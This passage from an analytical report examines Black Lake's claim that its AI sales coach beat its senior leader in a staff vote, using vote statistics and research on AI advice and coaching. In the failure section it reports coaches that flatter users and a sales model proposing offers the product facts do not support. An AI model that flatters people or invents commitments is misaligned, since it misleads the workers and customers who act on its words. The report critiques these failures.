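Liu can check this advice against the recording and act on it the same day, but it could still be wrong. A transcription error might have changed the day. Or Chen might have winced at the price, in which case Liu's note was right about the price and the transcript wouldn't show it. A good design would give the coach both the note and the transcript and let Liu reply.

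An experienced leader with time to read the transcript could have written the same message, so most of the improvement in this example comes from the recording.

### Whether models know how to sell

A coach with poor ideas about selling would give poor advice even with a perfect transcript. Su and colleagues tested how well 15 language models sell, using SalesLLM, a set of 1,805 sales scenarios in Chinese and English that cover financial services and consumer goods. Each model tried to sell to a simulated customer for up to 20 rounds. Half of the score reflected the customer's interest in buying at the end, and the other half came from the four-part standard.

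In Chinese, the best models scored higher than a group of human salespeople with at least a year's experience, who sold through a text window to a customer played by GPT-4o. The researchers describe these salespeople as junior to intermediate and warn against concluding that the models match experts. Scores also varied with the language and the customer. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 fell from 6.89 out of 10 in Chinese to 5.48 in English, and the average for six models fell from 6.79 with easy customers to 4.98 with hostile ones. All the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones probably sell better.

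Simulated customers are a weakness of such tests. In SalesLLM, the customer sometimes responded like a helpful assistant instead of a customer, though the team's special training cut the rate of this to 9%, from the 17% they measured with GPT-4o. Simulated customers may also be too easy to persuade. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja and Reddy, 2026) used customers designed to resist, but a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, still made a sale in 70.7% of its conversations. In a set of 11,627 real sales calls described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, more than 94% failed. The products and customers differed, but a small model is unlikely to be over ten times as persuasive as working salespeople.

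In the Javo trial, which ran with real customers from May to September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a general model with the same tools and instructions, or to no agent. On the 20 sites that had staff answering chats, some visitors got the human staff instead. Of the visitors who sent Javo at least one message, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a serious lead, against 11.20% for the human staff. The results ruled out Javo being more than 7% worse, but did not show that it was better. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with the human staff.

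Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, which has an interest in the result. The comparison with the human staff also has a problem. Visitors chose whether to start a chat, and Javo greeted them after 25 seconds on product pages, while the staff used each site's usual chat window, so the people who wrote to Javo may have differed from those who wrote to the staff. The comparison with the general model is more reliable because both agents had the same window and greeting. Javo's rate was 21.6% higher than the general model's, which is good evidence that further training can improve on instructions and retrieval alone, at least compared with the general model of that time.

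Together, these tests suggest that models can sell about as well as ordinary salespeople in typed conversations about fairly standard products. None involved a factory floor or a suspicious guard. They also don't show how a model compares with somebody like Black Lake's most experienced sales leader.

### Selling well and coaching well

A model that sold better than the leader might still coach worse. A seller has to find the next thing to say to a customer, while a coach looks back over a whole conversation, chooses the one or two mistakes that mattered, and explains them so that a particular person will do something different next time. These skills don't always go together in people either, and companies regularly promote their best salesperson and get a mediocre manager.

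Software can be good at judging sales conversations without selling anything. The Harvard institute's article describes an agent that reads a call's transcript during the call and decides only whether the salesperson should end it. Salespeople tend to stay on hopeless calls too long, and the researchers estimate that quitting them earlier could raise expected sales by more than 30%.

A model that talks fluently to customers can still misread them. Su and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sort Chinese sales conversations into five levels of interest in buying. It was right 70% of the time with plain instructions and 78% after seeing ten worked examples. A much smaller model they had trained on conversations labelled by experts was right 94% of the time. Newer general models would presumably beat GPT-4o, but a coach that mistakes politeness for interest will praise the wrong visits. A company with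 its own records of who bought could use them to train a model to avoid that mistake.

A coach must also know the person it is advising. One manager who tried CommCoach, and who runs professional training for a large organisation, complained that "It doesn't know me." He thought a coach who had worked with him for a while might know that he was too empathetic, while the software had only one rehearsal to go on. A coach that reads records of someone's visits over several months would have an advantage over CommCoach, and perhaps over a busy leader. It would still have to adapt its advice, since some of what works for an AI model won't work for a person. For example, a former delivery rider on a sales visit can't look up every product in a catalogue before answering, as a chat agent can.

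### How the advice goes wrong

The simplest way an AI coach can fail is by saying too much. Language models tend to write too much, and the Amazon team had to limit the length of their model's replies to make them sound like speech. If a coach made five points after each of four visits, by the evening a salesperson would have 20 things to improve, more than anyone can work on. A human leader with ten minutes has to choose what to mention, and developers need to limit the software in the same way, for instance to one suggested change per visit.

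Generic advice is harder to prevent. "Ask more open questions" is seldom useful because it suits nearly every sales conversation. The managers in the CommCoach study wanted concrete strategies for their own situations, and one pointed out that a leader with ten years' experience needs something different from a leader with two. Black Lake's senior salespeople have presumably heard the standard advice many times. Requiring the coach to quote the line it is commenting on helps, because it then has to turn "ask more open questions" into a remark about Chen's four phone calls.

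Invented facts can do more damage, since the salesperson may repeat them to a customer. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gave a small general model five imaginary products to sell, once with instructions to be a helpful assistant and once with instructions to be a responsible sales representative. With the sales instructions, the model proposed a concrete next step in all five cases instead of two. Its choice of product was clearly right in three of the five cases under either set of instructions, and some replies contained offers that the product facts did not support. Five cases prove little, but it is plausible that instructions can easily change how a model talks without improving its judgement. Javo's designers added a filter that checks prices, discounts and policy statements against the shop's data before the customer sees them. A coach could use the same filter before it tells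 Liu to promise Chen a feature.

Flattery is the failure that users are least likely to report. Developers train general assistants to be agreeable, and coaching instructions often make them more so. The instructions for Conversation Coach call for "a supportive coach, not a critic" and an encouraging ending, while those for CommCoach call for empathy and avoiding the word "should". Some encouragement is reasonable, because people stop listening to a coach who only finds fault, and several managers in the CommCoach study wanted to hear when they had done something well. But if the coach praises Liu's friendly manner and mentions the unnecessary discount only in passing, Liu will probably offer it again at the next factory. Before giving the coach to its staff, a company can check for flattery by running it on a few visits that experienced people agree went badly and counting how often it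 identifies them as bad.

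## What the vote can and cannot show

Liu's visit to Chen could have produced quite different advice, depending on who gave it and what they had read. Black Lake asked its most senior salespeople to decide which advice was better. Fortune's page, *China startup Black Lake's AI sales coach beat its most experienced leader*, gives their answer only as "seven out of 10".

"Seven out of ten" can mean that ten people voted and seven chose the AI, or that 70% of a larger group did. Black Lake has more than 420 salespeople, so its "most senior" could be ten people or fifty.

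### Seven of how many?

If ten people voted and none of them saw any real difference between the two sets of advice, each vote would be a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. The AI gets exactly seven votes in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in one, for a total of 176. The AI would therefore get seven or more votes by luck alone about 17% of the time, and the leader would do so just as often.

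The vote also gives a rough estimate of the share of similar salespeople who would choose the AI's advice. With seven votes out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If the true share were 35%, seven or more votes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 93%, seven or fewer would be equally rare. The result is reasonably compatible with any share in between, including one where a majority would choose the leader's advice.

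A larger group would change this considerably:

| Voters | Votes for the AI | Chance of at least that many by coin toss | 95% interval for the underlying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 35–93% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 46–88% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.3% | 55–82% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.004% | 60–79% |

With ten voters, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would need at least nine votes on the same side. If 70% of salespeople really preferred the AI's advice, it would get nine or ten votes only 15% of the time, so a contest of that size would usually miss a real preference. The usual approximation for the number of votes needed is

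n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The 0.2 in the denominator is the difference between a true share of 70% and an even split.

A 7–3 vote is still some evidence that most senior salespeople prefer the AI's advice. Someone who started out thinking that every share of support for the AI from 0 to 100% was equally likely would conclude from the vote that there was an 89% chance of a true majority for it. If Black Lake has only ten senior salespeople and all of them voted, the vote was not a sample, and most of them did prefer the AI's advice that day. It would still be uncertain whether they would prefer it again for other visits and whether salespeople elsewhere would agree.

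Selective reporting could also have made the AI look better, because founders tell conference audiences about the tests that came out well. If a company tried three versions of a coach, each no better than the leader, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would get seven or more votes out of ten. Nothing suggests that Black Lake held several contests, but Fortune's account does not rule it out.

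### How the company may have run it

Fortune does not say whether the voters knew which advice came from the AI. Removing the names would not have been enough to hide the source. Senior salespeople have probably heard this leader's advice for years and would recognise the leader's favourite phrases, and a language model's tidy paragraphs are easy to spot. A proper test would have had someone else rewrite both sets of advice in the same style and at about the same length.

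The number of cases is also missing. If everybody compared two pieces of advice about a single visit, the result is mainly about that visit, and the leader may have had a bad day. Using more visits helps, though less than the number of votes suggests, because a person who likes the AI's style once will probably like it again. Statisticians allow for this with

effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

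where m is the number of votes each person casts and r measures how alike one person's votes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten people judging five visits each cast 50 votes. If r is 0.3, those are worth about 23 independent votes, half of the 47 needed. About 21 people judging five visits each would be enough.

Whether the ballot was secret may matter more than either. Zhou sells AI agents and is openly enthusiastic about them, so a salesperson voting in front of him would have known which answer he preferred. The sales leader may also have been in the room, and few people want to embarrass a colleague who reviews their work. Those pressures work against each other, and an outsider can't tell which was stronger. In a group of ten, even small pressures can change the result. If five people honestly preferred the AI's advice, two more who wanted to please the founder would produce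 the reported result.

It is also unclear whose visits the voters were judging. Salespeople reading advice about their own visits would know what the customer was like and could tell if the coach had misunderstood. But they would also have a personal reason to prefer the gentler critic, which may have been the AI, since developers usually instruct AI coaches to be encouraging.

### A transcript against a paragraph

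The most important gap is that Fortune does not say whether the leader also got the recordings for the contest. If the leader had only the usual CRM paragraph, the contest compared software that had the full transcript with a person who had a summary, and the voters may have favored the software because it had the transcript.

Separating the two explanations takes four kinds of advice about the same visits:

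| | From the CRM note | From the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Sales leader | The leader's normal work, as Zhou described it | What the leader could do with a recording |
| AI coach | What the software can do without a recording | The AI coach fed by the pin |

Black Lake's contest probably compared the top left cell with the bottom right, which differ in both adviser and information. If senior salespeople scored each kind of advice from 0 to 10 without knowing its source, the AI could win that comparison by three points for very different reasons, as the invented scores below show.

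| What explains the win | Leader, note | Leader, transcript | AI, note | AI, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Judgement | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| The AI's use of long transcripts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The total gap splits into two parts:

(AI with transcript − leader with note) = (leader with transcript − leader with note) + (AI with transcript − leader with transcript).

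In the first row, the split is 3 + 0, because the leader is as good a coach as the software but had been working with too little information. In the second row it is 0 + 3, because the software gives better advice whatever it reads. The third row is also 0 + 3, but for a different reason. There the software advises no better than the leader from a one-paragraph note, but it finds things in 6,000 words of conversation that a tired person skims over. Telling the second and third rows apart requires also testing the AI with only the note.

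Each row would call for a different decision. If information explains the win, Black Lake could give its leader the transcripts of the most important visits and get much of the benefit on those, though it would still need software to cover the visits whose transcripts nobody has time to read. If judgement explains it, the leader's advice would fall short even with perfect information.

The leader may have had information that the AI lacked, since he or she has presumably met some of the customers and knows which salespeople exaggerate. A complete experiment would let both sides use what they normally know and vary only the note and the transcript. At 250 words a minute, the leader would need only eight hours to read the transcripts of twenty 40-minute visits.

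### Early research on advice from software

Psychologists compared advice from people and from software well before language models existed, and their early results seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people real data on past business students, such as test scores and work experience, and asked them to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data, so the people and the model had equal information, which may not have been true of Black Lake's contestants.

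In the first of five studies, 361 participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to 10 dollars. Those who had first watched the model make 15 predictions, and had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than they did. People forgave a human more readily than a model for the same mistake. If this applies to coaching, it matters whether Black Lake held its vote in the AI coach's first week or after months in which it had occasionally misheard a price.

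Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency when people had not seen the software fail. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half of the participants believed that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

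weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. On average, participants gave that weight to advice from an algorithm and a weight of 0.30 to advice from people. Logg and colleagues also pointed out that in the earlier experiments, participants who had not watched the model perform chose it more often than the human.

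The preference was weaker among experts. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. By that pattern, Black Lake's veterans should have been harder to win over than its new recruits. The parallel is loose, though, because advice on handling a factory owner has no correct answer to check it against, as an estimate of a weight does. The forecasters were also weighing the algorithm's advice against their own judgements, whereas Black Lake's voters were comparing two outside advisers.

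Later research explains some of the disagreement. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not need a personal approach. Sales coaching seems to need one. *Who do you choose?* (Biswas, Talukder and Khan, 2024) found a similar pattern in feedback at work. Employees trusted AI more than an experienced supervisor when the feedback followed a fixed formula, but preferred even an inexperienced human when it was discretionary. But a coach that quotes the customer's own words may feel more personal than a leader working from a paragraph, so these results do not necessarily predict that the AI would lose.

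The general reluctance is also small and shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If one random person rates an AI and another rates a human, the AI gets the higher rating about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no reluctance. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, so a vote for an AI in 2026 is less surprising than it would have been in 2015.

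### When readers do not know the source

Newer experiments use advice written by language models, which is much closer to coaching than a number is. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline and compared two well-rated human replies to each with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers hid the source of each reply from the 161 raters, whose jobs involved giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. Both models ranked above the top human reply. Raters often recognised the models' replies as AI-written and preferred them anyway.

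This is the published study most similar to Black Lake's vote, since people with experience of giving advice judged AI advice against human advice. The human advice was much weaker, however. A popular comment that a stranger wrote in five minutes is much less useful than the considered advice of a company's best sales leader. The raters also judged advice given to someone else and never learned whether it worked.

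Raters in the study scored GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality, so they did not prefer the more capable model. In a second study with 49 raters, the wording of the question affected which replies they chose. An AI model had revised both human replies and GPT-4o's. When asked for the best reply overall, raters tended to choose the revised human ones, but when asked which would help most over several months, the same raters tended to choose GPT-4o's. Revision had also lengthened the human replies from 113 words to 317 on average, and raters may have mistaken length for thoroughness. Black Lake's voters could likewise have given different answers to "Which advice is better?" and "Which would you follow at your next visit?"

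AI has done less well against experts. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of financial advice for a situation they had not seen before. Of these participants, 47.4% ranked expert-style advice first, 29.1% chose advice in the style of an online community, and 23.5% chose AI-style advice. The expert-style advice had about the same lead when the advice had no labels. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten qualities, and the two matched on the tenth, acknowledging risks. People could also tell the two apart without labels.

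The financial studies covered money rather than sales, and they tested a style of writing, not an actual expert who knows the reader. Still, their results suggest that the leader at Black Lake would have won if the leader was a real expert and had the same information as the AI. The AI's win therefore makes it more likely that the two had unequal information, although a good coaching agent could also simply be better than the AI advice in those studies.

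### When readers know the source

If the voters did know which advice came from the AI, most recent experiments suggest that it would have counted against the software. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, a study in the journal *Frontiers in Psychology*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting a performance review from their supervisor. Everybody read the same text, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions. The researchers varied only the account of who had written it. Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7, and these were the average scores:

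| Reaction | Human | Human, refined by AI | AI, refined by human | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Willingness to ask the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on relationship with supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
| Expected effect on own performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |

In the last two rows, 4 means no change. Participants expected feedback from an AI alone to help their performance slightly but harm their relationship with the supervisor. Feedback that a human wrote and an AI polished did not differ significantly from purely human feedback. General anxiety about AI explained little of these results.

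Participants were probably reacting in part to the supervisor. The AI-only version described a boss who passed on the software's text unchanged, and an employee could reasonably conclude that the boss didn't care. A coach that openly belongs to the company and doesn't pretend to be a manager would give less offence. Marót and colleagues also warn that people may react more strongly to an imagined review than they would to a real one at work. Only 64% of participants correctly remembered who had written the feedback, though the differences were larger among those who did.

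*Label Over Logic?*, a 2026 study of how people judge faulty arguments, found a similar order of preference. Participants preferred comments labelled as human to those labelled as AI, with mixtures of the two in between, and liked comments with no stated source least. Some suspected that comments with a human label came from an AI because the text was too polished, while others suspected that a person had written comments with an AI label because they contained typos.

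A bias against AI would make seven out of ten more impressive, since the software would have won despite being labeled as AI. But the participants in these experiments had no employer watching them choose and did not work for a company that sells AI agents. Black Lake's staff may have had a better opinion of AI than Hungarian office workers, or at least more reason to express one.

### Preferring advice and improving from it

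Even a fair vote would measure only which advice people liked. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, show how much people's liking for advice can differ from their use of it. They gave each of 273 trainee teachers one piece of feedback, written by an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT, on a badly written goal for a mathematics lesson. The trainees guessed who had written the feedback, then rated it and rewrote the goal.

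Trainees recognised ChatGPT's feedback 36% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options. Still, those who received ChatGPT's feedback found it more useful if they thought a human had written it. That belief may not have caused the higher ratings, because someone who disliked a message might have guessed "AI" for that reason.

The results were different in the rewriting task, where trainees carried out 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the students'. The differences between sources were not significant once Jacobsen and colleagues controlled for the quality of the feedback, which trained raters had scored. Only that quality significantly predicted whether trainees used the suggestions; their beliefs about the author and their opinion of the feedback did not. This part of the analysis included only 160 trainees,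 so it could have missed weaker effects.

If salespeople behave like these trainees, the three who voted for the leader might still follow good advice from the AI, and the seven who voted for the AI might ignore much of its advice. Black Lake could find out by checking later recordings for the changes the AI had suggested. Those changes would not prove that the advice was right. The trainees had to repair known faults in a sentence, whereas a sales visit has no list of known faults to check the advice against.

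A small experiment from July 2026 goes further by measuring skill. In *FaciliTrain*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that teaches people to lead group discussions. A learner listens to three artificial participants talk, replies aloud as the discussion leader, and gets feedback from an AI on techniques such as inviting a quiet person to speak or connecting two people's views. In the controlled part of the study, six people practised with the feedback and six without it. All twelve then led a new discussion with no help.

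The researchers scored how well each person used the techniques with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of a person's attempts that match the correct answers, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the person produces:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The group with AI feedback scored 0.63 and the group without it 0.64. But when the researchers showed each group the other way of practising, participants overwhelmingly preferred having the feedback. One asked what the meaning of practice was without it. Even the participant who would rather have had a human coach preferred AI feedback to practising alone.

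In *FaciliTrain*, people strongly preferred AI feedback but showed no measurable gain in skill from it. A company that had only asked them to vote would have declared the system a success. The study does not prove that AI feedback is useless, because groups of six are far too small for that, and Jiang and colleagues call the comparison of skill inconclusive. The group with feedback also had more experience to begin with, and the training lasted only about 20 minutes. Unlike at Black Lake, nobody compared the AI with a human coach.

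A coach who points out mistakes accurately could also lose a vote to one who is merely pleasant, because seeing one's mistakes is unpleasant. After training, people who got AI feedback felt 0.67 points less comfortable leading a discussion than before, while the others felt 0.33 points more comfortable. The AI feedback group had started out more comfortable, so some of the drop may be a return to normal. Experiments that count sales are needed to test whether AI coaching raises sales, and whether telling workers that an AI wrote their feedback changes that effect.

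### Why the salespeople's opinion is still worth something

The voters were better qualified than the participants in most of these studies. They sell this product to these customers and find out fairly quickly whether an approach has worked, whereas office workers imagining a performance review have no comparable check. A veteran who reads "call Chen today and ask to come on Thursday" can picture the call and has probably made many like it. Veterans can also recognise advice that sounds clever but would get a salesperson thrown out of a workshop.

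The senior salespeople's experience has limits. They know which visits ended in a contract but often not why. They are also judging what sounds right to them, and newer recruits may need simpler advice than veterans would choose for themselves.

The result carries more weight because the opponent was the company's most experienced leader, presumably someone the voters knew and had taken advice from. Voting against a respected colleague is more awkward than choosing between two strangers' advice, and it concedes that software may be good at something the voters have spent years learning. Professional pride and habit should both have favoured the leader. However, an old grievance could have worked against the leader, and seven people may simply have been tired of hearing the same advice.

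Experienced salespeople are unlikely to have preferred the AI's advice if it had been obviously bad, so the AI probably gave advice that several of them found sensible and specific. But the claim that the AI has better judgement than the leader needs much more support.

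## Whether AI coaching raises sales, and for whom

Black Lake's contest recorded opinions. Other companies have compared AI and human coaches by measuring workers' performance, some of them before anyone built a coach on a large language model. They used field experiments, which randomly assign workers to different treatments during their normal work. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap in performance probably comes from the coaching.

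### Three experiments at two fintech companies

The closest precedent is a set of three experiments that Luo, Qin and colleagues ran with two financial technology companies. They describe the experiments in *Coaching Sales Agents?*, a summary of their 2021 article in the *Journal of Marketing*. The AI coach was an older kind of speech-analysis software that examined sales agents' conversations with customers and produced feedback on them.

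In the first experiment, 429 agents trained on the job with either the AI coach or a human one. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from having the AI instead of a person, while those at the bottom and top gained little. The bottom-ranked agents got more feedback than they could absorb. The top-ranked agents showed the strongest AI aversion, which is reluctance to accept advice because it comes from an AI.

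The researchers then shortened the feedback and tried it on 100 other bottom-ranked agents, whose performance improved substantially. This supports the idea that the weakest agents had been overloaded. If they had just disliked software, a shorter message from the same software should not have helped much.

In the last experiment, 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents were assigned to the AI coach, a human coach, or human managers who passed on the AI's feedback. Both ranks did better with the combination of AI and manager than with either coach alone, and the bottom-ranked agents gained more from it. The top-ranked agents evidently could use the software's analysis when a person delivered it. But part of the benefit may have come from the managers explaining the feedback well, not only from its being delivered by a person.

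Taken at face value, these results suggest that Black Lake's best salespeople should have been among the hardest to win over.

### What happens when workers know that an AI wrote the feedback

Workers with an AI coach get different advice from workers with a human coach, and they also know that the advice comes from a machine. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) measured these two influences separately in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*. Their "deployment effect" is the change in performance caused by the quality of the AI's feedback, and their "disclosure effect" is the change caused by telling workers that an AI wrote it. Two of the four researchers also worked on the *Journal of Marketing* experiments, so the studies are not fully independent.

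The experiment took place in the call centre of a large financial company in Asia, where 265 new employees each made 100 calls a day for a month to borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans. Every day they received an email that quoted their mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either the AI or one of six experienced managers wrote the feedback, and the email attributed it at random to the AI or to a manager. About half of the employees were therefore told the wrong source, and neither they nor the managers knew it.

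| Who wrote the feedback | Who staff thought wrote it | Collected per day (local currency) | Change from the month before | Mistakes listed per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 | +1,811 | 23.5 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | +2,317 | 24.5 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | +380 | 11.0 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | +910 | 10.7 |

Employees who got feedback from the AI collected 12.9% more than those who got it from managers. Employees who believed their feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. In a survey afterwards, they trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

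For an employer that tells staff the coach is an AI, the relevant comparison is between the top and bottom rows of the table, where the AI's advantage was 6.9%. Disclosure reduced the gain the company could have had by passing the AI off as a manager by almost half. An employer in China would struggle to hide the AI, since it has to tell staff how it handles their recordings. Customers may be far more sensitive to disclosure than employees. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers early that the seller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%.

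It is unclear whether Black Lake's sales leader saw the recordings, which is the biggest gap in that story. The experiment also helps here, because the AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee per day. The AI found about twice as many mistakes as the managers and suggested more ways to fix each one, so its advantage did not come from reviewing more calls.

But each manager looked after 22 employees and had about 110 calls a day to review. In an eight-hour day, that leaves just over four minutes to listen to a call, find the mistakes and write the advice. The emails also did not name the manager, so employees could not give more weight to advice from a boss they respected. The comparison was fair in the information it gave each side, but it left out much of what a good human coach can do.

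Disclosing the AI coach reduced collections mainly among newer employees. Those who thought an AI was coaching them collected about 770 less per day if they had been at the company for less than two months, and about 830 less if they had been there for two to three months. Tong and colleagues found no significant loss among people with four months or more. They suggest giving AI feedback to veterans, who feel more secure in their jobs, and human feedback to novices.

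That would fit Black Lake's vote, but the "veterans" in this call centre had worked there for at most seven months, and all the employees were aged 18 to 22. Each of the four groups was also fairly small, so the study could have missed a moderate loss among the longer-serving staff.

### Which workers gain

Later studies tested other kinds of AI help and grouped workers by skill. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* (2024) describes a large field experiment with an "AI supervisor", software that collects data on how salespeople work and gives them feedback. This software resembles Black Lake's tool about as closely as the fintech coach did.

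Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Some of the agents were given a tool that suggests replies during a chat with a customer. The tool used GPT-3, an early large language model, and most agents who received it got it in late 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose the order in which agents got access, so the researchers compared each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who did not have the tool yet. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour.

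In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each after-sales chat, and the human agent could use, change or ignore the draft.

| Study | Weakest or least experienced workers | Strongest workers |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Little gain over a human coach, until the feedback was shorter | Little gain over a human coach |
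| *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* | Higher productivity | Lower productivity |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 30% more problems resolved per hour | Small gain in speed, slightly lower quality |
| Ni and colleagues | Shorter chats and the largest rise in customer ratings | Lower ratings, and more customers returning with the same problem |

The strongest workers got little or no benefit from AI help in all four studies, probably because these systems mainly spread what good workers already do. The developers of the GPT-3 tool gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it. Newcomers who follow its suggestions pick up the experts' habits. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Experts who follow the same suggestions get a blend of what they and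 their peers were already doing.

Live suggestions are not quite coaching, because a worker can copy a good reply without learning anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for learning by measuring agents' work during outages of the tool. Agents still worked faster than they had before they first got it, and the improvement was largest among those who had followed its suggestions closely. So at least some of the improvement came from skill the agents had gained.

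Live suggestions can also do harm that a coach might avoid. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant in one chat, they spent more time away from that chat and replied more slowly later in it. Comments that arrive after a factory visit cannot interrupt it. But the AI supervisor, which gave feedback on salespeople's work, also made the best ones less productive, mostly because they dealt with customers less efficiently. They may have been adding unnecessary steps.

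In the Alibaba trial, the assistant raised customers' ratings of the service on average, but it had no significant effect on how many came back within three days with the same problem. Salespeople could similarly vote for an AI coach that does not raise their sales.

AI does not always help weaker salespeople most. Fox School of Business' *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* describes an experiment with 40 telemarketing agents and 3,144 calls, in which a chatbot handled the scripted opening and people did the persuading. The agents with this help almost doubled their credit-card sales. Experts enjoyed the harder conversations and wrote new sales scripts from them, while beginners felt overwhelmed. The chatbot took over routine work instead of giving advice, which left more time for the work experts do better. A company that wants more from its best salespeople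 might do better to have AI write their CRM notes than coach them.

### Why Black Lake's veterans may have differed

Black Lake's senior salespeople preferred their AI coach, unlike the top-ranked agents in the fintech experiments, who resisted theirs. Several differences between the two cases could explain this.

One possible explanation, which requires nothing unusual to have happened, is that the voters were "senior" in length of service rather than sales rank. Some of them may then sell only moderately well. Long-serving salespeople in the middle of the ranking would belong to the group that gained most from the AI coach in the first fintech experiment. They would also have the security that may have protected the longer-serving loan collectors from the disclosure effect.

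Black Lake's vote did not measure sales performance, so it does not contradict the fintech companies' sales results, but it is hard to reconcile with their top agents' aversion to AI. A vote should reflect that attitude more directly than sales figures do. If Black Lake's veterans had shared it, they should have voted for the leader, unless the ballot hid the source of the advice or they wanted to please Zhou.

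Newer models also write much better advice. The loan company's system converted a call to text, measured how closely it matched good calls, and retrieved stored wording to recommend. A daily list of two dozen departures from a script would probably insult an expert. A language model can instead write that Chen complained about four phone calls and Liu changed the subject. In the Alibaba trial, however, the assistant used a language model, and top performers still used it less than their colleagues did and were more sceptical of it. Better writing probably helped Black Lake's coach, but it does not seem to be enough to win over experts.

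The human coaches that the AI was compared with may have mattered more. The loan company's managers listened to recorded calls before giving advice, while Black Lake's leader may have had only the CRM notes. This difference, together with the loose meaning of "senior", seems the most plausible explanation.

Black Lake held the vote among its senior salespeople, who usually gain least from this kind of help. If AI coaching does raise the company's sales, most of the increase will probably come from recent recruits, and the veterans' vote is little evidence of how much those recruits would gain. The fintech experiments suggest that the weakest recruits should get only a small part of the advice the software could give.

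### Newer tests of AI coaching

Language models now allow AI to coach softer skills than following a script. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans comforted an AI character who had, for example, just lost a job. Each held three four-minute typed conversations. Between conversations, some got nothing, some watched two short videos of a human coach, some got written feedback from an AI coach that had read their conversation, and some got both the videos and the feedback.

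The researchers scored the conversations on six habits, such as acknowledging the other person's feelings and not giving unsolicited advice. The videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26. One standard deviation was 2.9 points, and scores before the training ranged from −11 to 12. The improvement was less widespread than the averages suggest, since only 21.6% of the people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% with the videos and 2.9% with no coaching.

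Some of these habits matter in sales as well. About a fifth of the AI coach's comments were instructions to encourage the other person to say more, and nearly a quarter were instructions to hold back advice. Liu needed both after he answered Chen's complaint with a speech about quality control. The similarity is limited, though, because a salesperson eventually has to propose something.

The human coach was at a serious disadvantage in this trial. The videos lasted 92 seconds in total and were the same for everyone, while the AI commented on what each person had written. A human coach who had read the conversations might have done as well. A language model also scored the conversations, which could favour people who had just learned what a language model rates highly. But when 150 human raters compared pairs of conversations, they largely agreed with the model's ranking. Nobody in the trial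 comforted a real person, and the researchers measured the improvement only in the next two conversations.

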